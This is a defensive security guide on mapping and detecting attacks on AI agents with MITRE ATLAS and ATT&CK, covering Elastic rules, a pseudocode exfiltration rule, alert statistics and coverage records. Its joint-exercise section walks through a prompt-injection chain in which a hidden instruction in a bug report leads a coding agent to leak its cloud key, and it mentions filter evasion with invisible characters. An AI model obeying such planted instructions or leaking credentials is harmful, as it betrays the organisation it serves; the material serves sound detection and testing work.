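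What a company can log also depends on its suppliers. For example, Elastic's recent rules for Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI use the caller's identity and network location, while one for ChatGPT Enterprise reads users' messages. A rule for Microsoft Foundry, a service for running models, raises an alert when somebody changes a content filter. A similar alert is worth having for other services, because an attacker who weakens a filter also disables any detection that depends on its decisions.

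Recording prompts and tool calls before they reach the supplier works best for an agent that the company builds itself. With a finished assistant such as Copilot, retrieval happens inside the supplier's service, and the customer may not see which passages the model received. Suppliers may also withhold their system prompts, filter scores or the exact model version. The team should mark those fields "not available from supplier" rather than leave them empty, so that an analyst doesn't assume that a missing tool call means the agent called no tool.

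### How ATT&CK builds a detection

Until version 18, ATT&CK's advice on detection was often a single sentence. ReversingLabs, a software-security company, gives the example "Monitor for PowerShell execution". An engineer reading that would know which log to open but not how to distinguish an attacker from an administrator. *From Text to Telemetry* (ipninichuck, 2025), a post by a member of Google's staff, complained that every analyst read these notes but engineers could not easily use them.

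The detection strategies and analytics that replaced them are linked to each other. *MITRE ATT&CK v18* (SteveHeart, 2025) explains that each analytic also links to the relevant log sources and data components.

Many detection strategies describe a sequence rather than one event. MITRE calls one of them "Behavioral Detection of Remote SSH Logins Followed by Post-Login Execution". Administrators log in over SSH and run commands every day, so neither event is suspicious by itself. An analytic has to connect the two and then find what is unusual about the pair. The strategy for supply-chain attacks similarly follows a package from tampering through installation to its first run.

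This approach suits prompt injection because agents routinely read web pages and send e-mails, so a detection for either event alone would produce mostly false alarms.

An analytic needs more work before it can serve as a detection rule. Nir Mishal told ReversingLabs that organisations must map the analytics to their own telemetry and tune them. As of version 20, MITRE's detection strategies for mobile devices account for the limits on what Android and iOS let defenders see. Strategies for rented models would similarly need to allow for records that defenders can't get.

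### What a team has to write for ATLAS

ATLAS still doesn't appear to have an equivalent to ATT&CK's detection guidance. In release 2026.07, an entry such as Search Open Technical Databases has fields for its description, platforms, maturity and ATT&CK reference, but none for detection. MITRE could add detection fields in any monthly release, so a team should search each new file for "detection" and "analytic" before writing its own detections.

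ATLAS's mitigations are a starting point, but they describe how to prevent attacks rather than how to detect them. A team can use ATT&CK's structure to write its own detections for AI attacks.

| Part | Purpose in ATT&CK | A team's own entry for data theft through an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Detection strategy | Describes the behaviour | An agent reads untrusted content, then sends data to an unusual destination |
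| Analytic | Gives the logic for one platform | One version for the company's own agent and another for its rented assistant |
| Log source | Shows where the records come from | The agent's gateway, the mail server and the supplier's audit log |
| Data component | Names the kind of record | "Content read by model" and "agent tool call", which ATT&CK doesn't have |

ATLAS's platform labels are too broad for analytics. "Agentic AI" covers both a coding agent on a laptop and a customer-service agent in the cloud, and their logs have almost nothing in common. It is better to write one analytic for each product, starting with the techniques the team ranked highest.

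### ATLAS data in existing tools

The ATLAS data file is in YAML, a plain-text format, and MITRE provides scripts that convert it to STIX and to Navigator layers. The ATLAS Navigator is adapted from the ATT&CK Navigator, so an analyst who can use the ATT&CK version can also use this one.

Other tools build on these files. ThreatQ, a threat-intelligence platform, has separate feeds for ATLAS techniques and ATLAS case studies. MISP stores each technique as a "cluster", an entry that analysts can attach to a report before sharing it with other organisations. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, holds a copy of the cluster file that lists MITRE's STIX and Navigator data as its source.

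Converting ATLAS data for other tools can introduce errors. An update to the MISP clusters removed the suffix "(ATLAS)" from at least ten names, including "Valid Accounts" and "Active Scanning", which are also ATT&CK technique names. Someone who searches by name could now attach the wrong technique. The same update listed Domains (AML.T0008.002), which covers attackers acquiring web addresses for later use, under Discovery, although it belongs under Resource Development. MISP may have corrected these problems since, but a team should import a few techniques it knows well and compare them with MITRE's file before relying on the rest.

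Third-party rules need the same check. *atlas-detect 0.1.0*, a software library that searches text for signs of more than 90 AI attack techniques, labels AML.T0000 "Active Scanning". In ATLAS, that identifier belongs to Search Open Technical Databases, and Active Scanning is AML.T0006. The library's "Active Scanning" pattern includes phrases such as "probe the model" and "map the API", which a developer might well type during ordinary work. However, the library only logs these matches and rates them as informational.

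In May 2026, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) described an ATLAS AI Agent as planned, and a public repository for it now exists. The agent answers questions using a database of links between ATLAS entries. An analyst could use it to find candidate techniques, but should still copy the identifiers from the data file.

### How Elastic's rules use ATLAS

Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* is a useful example of how to tag a detection in both ATT&CK and ATLAS. It raises an alert when an AI tool on a Mac connects to an unfamiliar web domain. The rule lists AI programs to watch, such as Claude, Cursor and Ollama, and many domains to ignore.

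The ignored domains are also the rule's main weakness, because they include all of amazonaws.com and github.io, where almost anyone can host something. An attacker who used either would raise no alert. The program list causes false alarms because it includes general tools such as npx and yarn, which developers use to install software, and Elastic warns that testing new AI tools will also trigger alerts. A company that copied the rule would need to adjust both lists.

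Elastic puts the ATT&CK technique, Web Protocols (T1071.001), in a structured field with its name, tactic and link. The ATLAS identifier is only a text tag, so a dashboard that reads only the structured field will leave ATLAS out. The tag also changed from "T0086" in version 5 of the rule to "AML.T0072" in version 7, which is a different technique written in a different format. A search for one format would miss rules that use the other.

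Elastic probably also keeps a copy of the ATLAS data with its rules. A third-party mirror of what appears to be Elastic's rule repository contains MITRE's data file for version 5.1.0, and Ruben Groenewoud, who co-authored the change that added the file, writes for Elastic Security Labs. But a mirror can be old or altered, so this doesn't confirm what is in Elastic's repository today.

At least 13 Elastic rules have had ATLAS tags, equivalent to 0.7% of the 1,781 rules Elastic Security Labs has graded. The true share is probably higher, because detection.fyi already listed 24 rules in Elastic's category for language models in June, without showing most of their tags. Of the 13, detection.fyi shows eight among the rules dated 23 to 27 October 2026. The other five are the rules for unusual domains and sensitive files, and one each for encoding data before a network connection, compiling programs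 and Bedrock.

For an exact figure, a team can download the rules, search for "Mitre Atlas" and count each matching rule once. The team should include both tag formats and report the download date with the count. The count would measure how widely Elastic uses the ATLAS labels, not how many attacks on AI its rules can detect.

Expel, which monitors security for its customers, uses both vocabularies, as Elastic does. Its *Mapping AI detections to MITRE ATLAS* reports that the company puts ATLAS labels beside the ATT&CK ones on its AI-related detections.

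### One detection in both vocabularies

The rule below flags an agent that reads untrusted content and then sends data to a destination that isn't on an approved list. It uses only that list and fields from the minimum log record.

```
RULE: Untrusted content followed by an unusual outbound tool call

ATLAS 2026.07:  AML.T0051.001  LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect
                AML.T0086      Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation
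ATT&CK v20:     T1567          Exfiltration Over Web Service

FOR EACH tool call that can send data outside the company:

    untrusted = the agent read outside content earlier in this session,
                OR used a memory that came from outside content

    unusual   = the destination is not on this agent's approved list
                AND the agent has not used it in the past 30 days
                AND the user did not name it in their own message

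    IF untrusted AND unusual:
        raise an alert
        attach the content, the tool call, the user and the model version
```

The condition on memory covers instructions planted in an earlier session. The last condition prevents an alert when a user asks the agent to send a report to a new client. It must check only the user's own message, because an attacker can write the destination into a document.

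"Unusual" needs a different definition for some agents. Nearly every address a recruitment agent writes to is new. An attacker who has applied for a job could also have the files sent to the address on their application, which the agent has a good reason to use. For this agent, the rule should check whether an e-mail to one applicant contains another applicant's files.

The ATT&CK identifier may also need to change. T1567 fits a tool that uploads data to a web service, but Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol (T1048) probably fits ordinary e-mail better.

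The rule will miss an attacker who uses an approved destination, as the EchoLeak researchers did with a Microsoft Teams address. It will also miss attacks that delete data or change an answer without sending anything out. Those attacks need separate rules. An Elastic rule, which detection.fyi tags AML.T0101, partly covers deletion by raising an alert when an AI coding agent runs a command that destroys cloud servers or accounts.

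### False alarms and a second signal

Many companies will also have a classifier that tries to recognise malicious prompts. As with the document filter described earlier, most of its alarms will be false. The rule above can provide a second signal.

Suppose a company has 200,000 prompts a day, of which 10 are malicious. The classifier catches 90% of the malicious prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. That gives 9 true alerts and about 2,000 false ones. Now suppose the SOC receives an alert only if an unusual outbound tool call follows the flagged prompt, which happens for 60% of the true alerts and 0.1% of the false ones.

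| Alerts per day | True | False | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 9 | about 2,000 | 0.4% | 90% |
| Classifier and second signal | 5.4 | 2 | 73% | 54% |

*Precision* is the share of alerts that are genuine, and here it rises from 9/2,009 to 5.4/7.4. *Recall* is the share of attacks that raise an alert. At five minutes an alert, analysts would spend about 167 hours a day on alerts with the classifier alone, and 37 minutes a day with the second signal.

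Getting the same precision by improving the classifier would be much harder. If it still caught 90% of attacks, it would have to cut its false alarms from one in 100 harmless prompts to about one in 60,000.

These numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If the second signal appeared in 1% of false alerts instead of 0.1%, there would be 20 false alerts a day and precision would fall to 21%. Precision would also fall to 21% if the company had one malicious prompt a day instead of ten. A team has to measure the rates on its own agents, which it can do by recording the outcome of each alert. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) similarly compared alerts from network rules at a commercial SOC with incident reports, to separate the rules that helped detect incidents from those that mainly produced noise.

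The second signal should come from a different kind of record. Elastic's ChatGPT Enterprise rule requires two or more jailbreak techniques in a user's messages, so a document quoting a single jailbreak phrase doesn't raise an alert, but an article quoting several still would. A suspicious prompt and an odd tool call are less likely to have the same innocent cause than two phrases in the same message. Elastic (2026) also has a rule that combines an alert about malicious behaviour on a computer with evidence that an AI assistant started the process. The rule rates every match as critical, which seems too high for a combination that developers may trigger by accident.

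Of the 4.6 attacks a day that raise no alert, the classifier misses one. It flags the other 3.6, but they raise no alert because the SOC also requires a second signal, an outbound call. If an agent can do serious harm without sending data out, such as by approving a payment, the team should accept that action as a second signal too. It should also keep the classifier's 2,000 daily flags in the log, even though nobody reads them. After a confirmed attack, an analyst can search them for the same text and find attempts that raised no alert.

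## Testing defences, measuring coverage and keeping mappings current

A detection rule can look correct and never raise an alert, so a team has to attack its own systems to check that its rules work. For a technique such as PowerShell abuse, the team can run a ready-made test from Atomic Red Team. Testing for attacks on AI takes more preparation, because a model may respond differently to the same test each time and the attacker often moves on to systems that don't use AI.

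### A joint exercise across both frameworks

In a joint exercise, testers carry out an attack while defenders watch their logs, and the two groups compare notes after each step. The coding agent in the ranking example above would be a good target because it reads public bug reports, runs commands and holds a cloud key.

| Step | Technique | What the SOC should see | What other teams should see |
|---|---|---|---|
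| A tester files a bug report with a hidden instruction, and the agent follows it | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | Possibly a flag from the injection filter | Machine-learning engineers: the full text in the agent's log, and the model version |
| The agent reads its cloud key and sends it to the tester's server | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) and Credentials In Files (T1552.001) | An alert for untrusted content followed by an unusual outbound call | Application security: the tool call with its arguments, and whether anyone had to approve it |
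| The tester logs in to the cloud account with the key | Cloud Accounts (T1078.004) | A login from an unfamiliar address | Cloud administrators: what else the key can open |
| The tester turns off the account's audit log | Disabling cloud logs, under ATT&CK's Defense Impairment tactic | An alert for the change itself, because later events may be missing | Cloud administrators: which accounts have permission to do this |
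| The tester downloads files | Data from Cloud Storage (T1530) | Network or billing records, if the audit log is off | The files' owner: which files left |

The ATLAS identifiers come from release 2026.07, and the team should check the ATT&CK ones in version 20.

The testers should attack a copy of the agent that has the same model version, settings and logs as the real one. The key should open only a test account with decoy files. They should file the bug report in a private copy of the tracker, because other people's agents might read a public report and follow the instructions in it.

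The SOC will probably notice the login first, since many teams already have a rule for unfamiliar addresses. An analyst who treats it as an ordinary key theft will revoke the key and close the case. The developers then give the agent a new key, the agent reads the same bug report, and the new key leaks too. The exercise should count as a success only if somebody traces the theft to the bug report and removes the report.

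Testing each step separately would not reveal this problem. *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary*, a TechRadar opinion article by a director at the software company Cribl, similarly argues from Anthropic's study of banned accounts that defenders learn more from the order and timing of techniques than from the number used.

Defenders in a joint exercise also have the advantage of knowing what is coming. IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR* describes the same limitation in MITRE's tests of commercial security products. MITRE names the attacker it will imitate months in advance, and vendors may adjust their products during the test. An alert that appears only after an adjustment shows that the product can detect an attack its vendor already knows about. The testers should therefore repeat the exercise some weeks later with different wording and a different server,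 without warning the analysts.

### What MITRE's Secure AI project built

In May 2026 Cunningham and Dotter reported that MITRE's Secure AI project had produced guidance and playbook structures for emulating attacks on AI, and that its initial scenarios included prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. The project wrote the supporting code as playbooks for Ansible, a tool that sets up computers from written instructions, so that a team can choose which model to attack. A team could then run the same attack before and after a supplier changes its model.

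MITRE planned to publish the code through the ATLAS pages on GitHub and to write plugins for Caldera, its program for automating emulated attacks. It doesn't appear to have released either yet, so for now a team has to write its own tests. The chatbot scenarios would in any case cover only the first step of the exercise above.

### How many failed attempts are enough

A tester who tries an injection once and sees it fail has learned very little. If an attack works 5% of the time, the chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, the tester needs *n* attempts, where

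*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

and *p* is the success rate of a single attempt. For *p* = 0.05 this gives 58.4, so the tester needs 59 attempts.

| True success rate | Chance that 20 attempts all fail | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of a success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in a million | 5 |
| 20% | 1% | 14 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |

By the same calculation, an attack that has failed in all 20 attempts could still have a true success rate as high as about 14%, since an attack with that rate would fail 20 times in a row about one time in 20. After 59 straight failures, the equivalent limit is about 5%.

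These figures assume that the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. To come close to this, the tester should start each attempt in a fresh session with empty memory, and keep the model version and settings the same. If the settings make the model always give the same answer to the same text, 59 identical attempts provide no more evidence than one.

Wording can also break the assumption. Suppose one wording in 20 always works and the other 19 never do. The average success rate is 5%, but a tester who picks one wording at random and repeats it 59 times still has a 95% chance of seeing only failures. It is better to try many wordings repeatedly, such as 20 wordings in ten sessions each, and to report the results for each wording separately.

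Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, similarly warn that an attack success rate from one session may not be reproducible, so testers need repeated runs to get even a rough figure. They also recommend prompts that suit the application, such as banking questions for a bank's chatbot. One study they review used tricks such as invisible characters to get past widely used filters, in some cases every time. Testing with only plain text could therefore make a filter look much more effective than it is.

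Testing a detection rule doesn't always require all these attempts. Once an injection has worked, the team can save the log records and replay them whenever it changes the rule. This shows whether the rule still detects that attack, but not whether the injection still works on the model or whether the agent's logs still arrive. Similarly, if the injection fails on the day of the joint exercise, the testers can use the key as if the injection had succeeded and continue with the remaining steps.

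### Why ATT&CK coverage maps mislead

Repeated attempts are less of a problem with ordinary techniques, but a green cell on a coverage map still overstates what one successful test proves. SpecterOps' *Part 13* (2024) explains that different tools can carry out the same behaviour in different ways, so a team that detects one tool may miss the others.

In *Beyond the Heatmap*, written for the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, Feffer (2026) proposes measuring coverage by how many of a technique's implementations a team can detect. An implementation is a distinct way of carrying out a technique. For example, an attacker can create a scheduled task in Windows (T1053.005) with PowerShell, with schtasks.exe or by changing the Registry directly. If a technique has eight known implementations and a team's rules detect two, its implementation coverage is 2/8, although an ordinary coverage map would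 show the technique in green.

Feffer also scores the quality of the signals that a rule uses. *Robustness* is how hard the signal is for an attacker to avoid, and *precision* is how well it separates attacks from normal activity. A rule can do well on one and badly on the other. MITRE's *Volt Typhoon*, the ATT&CK entry on a Chinese state-sponsored group, records that the group saved a copy of ntds.dit, the Active Directory database, in the folder C:\Windows\Temp. A rule that looks for that file in that folder is probably precise, because administrators have little reason to put it there. But it isn't robust, because the group can choose another folder. A rule that detects any program reading the database would be harder to avoid, but backup software would set it off.

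The Center has built a free calculator for these measures. It reads Sigma rules, identifies the log fields they use and compares them with a catalogue of implementations. The Center built that catalogue by using a language model to break down ATT&CK's examples and Atomic Red Team's tests.

Two case studies show what the approach adds. The study of 144 Sigma rules mentioned earlier found that ATT&CK tags are a poor guide to detection quality. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense examined Windows detections for Volt Typhoon's behaviour and found that high technique coverage can hide gaps in implementation coverage, robustness and precision.

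Technique coverage can be much higher than implementation coverage. Suppose a threat group uses ten techniques and a team has a tagged rule for nine of them, giving 90% technique coverage. If those ten techniques have 50 implementations and the rules detect 15, implementation coverage is 30%. If attackers could easily avoid ten of those 15 detections, the team can dependably detect five implementations, or 10%.

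Implementation coverage depends on which implementations the Center found and how finely it divided them, and an attacker may use one that isn't in the catalogue. The measure also gives rare and common implementations equal weight. The field-level work so far covers Sysmon and Windows Security events, so a team can't use the calculator for prompt logs or tool calls. To apply the same idea to indirect prompt injection, the team could list and test every route into its agent, such as web pages, bug reports, e-mails and add-ons.

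### Problems with other coverage figures

Counting rules is no better a way to measure coverage than counting green cells, because ten rules for one technique may all detect the same implementation of it. MITRE's *Analytic Coverage Comparison* (2024) lists how many rules four public collections have for each technique, which helps an engineer find rules to copy.

Some rules don't work at all. Help Net Security's *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (2026) reports that the security vendor Conifers assessed 14,652 detections and found that 47% of detections in the average organisation needed attention. Some had faulty logic or searched the wrong table, and others relied on logs that had stopped arriving. The rest duplicated other rules or raised so many false alarms that analysts ignored them. All of them still appeared as deployed on a dashboard. Conifers measured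 only its own customers and recommends AI as the remedy, so the 47% may not apply elsewhere. A team can still check its own rules for the same faults.

Published averages also depend on what the vendor counts. Conifers put average protection at 64% of the ATT&CK techniques *relevant* to each organisation. Another vendor cites an average of 21% of ATT&CK techniques in Help Net Security's *UltraViolet Cyber Equinox measures detection coverage against MITRE frameworks* (2026). These figures don't necessarily conflict, because an organisation can exclude many techniques from the count by judging them irrelevant.

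UltraViolet also says that one customer could increase its coverage from 59 to 136 of 222 ATT&CK techniques by adopting the detections it recommended. This result counts mapped techniques rather than implementations, and it doesn't cover ATLAS, for which the company offers a similar scorecard.

AI can speed up the mapping but doesn't show whether a detection works. @IT's *「セキュリティ専門家と同等の結果」 Microsoftが公開したAI支援の脅威分析ワークフローの中身* (2026) ("'Results equal to security experts'") describes a Microsoft workflow in which a language model compares threat reports with existing detections and labels each behaviour as covered or not covered. Microsoft claims its AI extracts techniques about as well as experts do, but advises treating the output as a hypothesis until a team has tested it on real telemetry.

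### A coverage record for AI techniques

Instead of one colour for each ATLAS technique, a team can record four things about each combination of technique and system:

- Logged: whether the records an investigator would need are arriving.
- Detected: whether a rule is supposed to raise an alert.
- Tested: how many attempts the team made, how many worked and how many raised an alert.
- Blocked: whether a control stops the attack regardless of how the model responds.

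The entries below are invented, and use the coding agent again.

| Technique | Logged | Detected | Tested | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) | Yes, with the full text | Yes, if an unusual outbound call follows | 200 attempts, 12 successes, 10 of them with an alert | No |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration | Yes | Yes | 30 attempts by three methods, no successes, alerts for two methods | Yes, the agent can't write to the file |
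| AI Supply Chain Compromise, through an add-on | Installations only | No | No | Partly, by a list of approved add-ons |

The model resisted 188 of the 200 injections, but the record still has "no" under "Blocked" because an attacker can keep filing bug reports until one works. Restricting what the agent can send works even when an injection succeeds.

Blocking and detection also need separate columns because one can happen without the other. NetSPI's *How to Paint a Comprehensive Threat Detection Landscape* points out that a control may prevent an action without leaving a log. In the second row, one method of changing the configuration failed without raising an alert, so the SOC doesn't know that somebody is trying.

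Testers should record the raw counts as well as the detection rate. If 10 of 12 successful injections trigger alerts, the detection rate is 83%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 98%. The record should also include the test date, the ATLAS release and the model version, because a result for an earlier model is weak evidence about the current one.

Some techniques, such as training a proxy model on the attacker's own computer, leave nothing for the defender to see. The team should mark these "not observable" rather than count them as gaps, since no new rule would fix them. For managers, a count for each column is less misleading than one percentage. In the table above, the team has tested two of three combinations and fully blocked one.

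### How the Defense Evasion split affected rules and dashboards

Coverage figures can also change when MITRE reorganises ATT&CK. On 28 April 2026, version 19 replaced the Defense Evasion tactic with two new ones.

| Attacker's behaviour | Version 18 | Version 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding from defences that still work, such as by obfuscating files | Defense Evasion (TA0005) | Stealth (TA0005) |
| Damaging the defences, such as by stopping endpoint protection | Defense Evasion (TA0005) | Defense Impairment (TA0112) |

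Separating Stealth from Defense Impairment is useful because the two need different responses. An analyst looks for hidden activity by comparing it with normal behaviour, but a disabled security tool needs immediate repair. Suppose a team covered 30 of 40 Defense Evasion techniques (75%). After the split, it might find that it covers 25 of 28 Stealth techniques (89%) but only 5 of 12 Defense Impairment techniques (42%), a weakness that was not visible in the combined figure.

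Reusing TA0005 caused the more awkward problems. A search for the name "Defense Evasion" in updated data finds nothing, which somebody will soon notice, but a search for TA0005 still works and returns fewer techniques. Cybersecurity360, an Italian security site, warned before the release that rules based on TA0005 would keep running while their coverage shrank unnoticed.

This affects rules and dashboards that select alerts by tactic, but not rules that look for a particular event and carry the tactic only as a label. For example, a SOC might have a rule that raises the priority when the same computer has alerts for both TA0005 and Credential Access (TA0006). Before the split, this rule would catch an intruder who stopped the endpoint protection and then stole passwords. Once the team retags the first alert as TA0112, the rule no longer matches, even though both detections still work. The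 team has to add TA0112 to the rule.

Technique identifiers changed too. A Cybersecurity360 article listed T1562, Impair Defenses, as deprecated, which affects the joint exercise because disabling cloud logs was one of its sub-techniques in version 18. The article also described plans to split Process Injection (T1055) and remove Modify Registry (T1112). It appeared before the release and called the new tactic "Impair Defenses", so a team should confirm each change in MITRE's own files.

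Relabelling rules takes judgement as well as a script. A copy of Splunk's *defense evasion* page from before that tactic was split listed a rule for Windows' HTML Help program starting another process and a rule for an administrator letting users skip two-factor authentication. The first belongs under Stealth because it concerns the abuse of a trusted Windows program. The second concerns a weakened control, so an engineer has to look up its technique in the current release. SCYTHE's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Just Dropped. Here's What Changed and Why It Matters* allows one to two hours for updating coverage maps and a few related checks. That seems optimistic for a large team, since 300 rules at two minutes each would take ten hours.

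ATLAS had not adopted the split by release 2026.07, three months later, so the link from its Defense Evasion tactic now leads to ATT&CK's Stealth tactic. Stealth fits malware that deceives a classifier, but not an attacker who turns off an agent's safety filter. In the second case, the analyst should choose the ATT&CK tactic that matches what the attacker did, and check whether a later ATLAS release has changed the link.

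### A routine for new releases

A team doesn't have to adopt every release immediately. ATLAS grew by about 31 techniques and sub-techniques between November 2025 and May 2026, roughly five a month, and most of them won't affect a given company.

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Every ATLAS release (monthly) | Run a script that compares the new data file with the last one. Review only the entries that appear in the team's rules, incident records or priority list, and any technique whose maturity has changed to Realized |
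| Every quarter | Adopt the latest ATLAS release for new work, and check whether its new techniques apply to any system in the inventory |
| Every major ATT&CK release (April and October) | Read the changelog, update rules and dashboards, and repeat the tests for anything that changed |
| Every minor ATT&CK release | Check for corrections to identifiers in use |
| Whenever a model, tool or memory setting changes | Repeat the tests for that system |

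One named engineer should run the comparison, and a second person should approve changes to live rules. If MITRE changes the file's layout, as it did for ATLAS in 2026, and this breaks the script, the engineer should fix the script before trusting a report of "no changes".

MITRE publishes a changelog for each major ATT&CK release in both human-readable and JSON versions. A script can handle some of the changes. When MITRE *revokes* an entry, another entry replaces it, so the script can suggest the new identifier. When MITRE *deprecates* an entry, nothing replaces it, and an engineer has to decide what to do with the rule. A "patch" to an entry usually just corrects a typo or a link, but a major version change calls for rereading the entry. In ATT&CK version 19, the entries with major version changes included Application Log Content, the data component that comes closest to describing a log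 of prompts.

The team should report coverage under both the old and new versions for one release. The 59 techniques in UltraViolet's example were 26.6% of the 222 in version 19, but would be 26.0% of the 227 in version 20 if none of them had changed. A manager who saw only the newer figure might think a detection had stopped working.

Old incident records should keep their original identifiers and version numbers, and any updated identifier should go in a separate field. *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, the advisory on Volt Typhoon from the US cyber security agency CISA, states that it uses version 14 of ATT&CK. An analyst who finds TA0005 in a record from that period therefore knows that it meant Defense Evasion, and can use the plain description to decide whether the attacker was hiding or damaging the defences.
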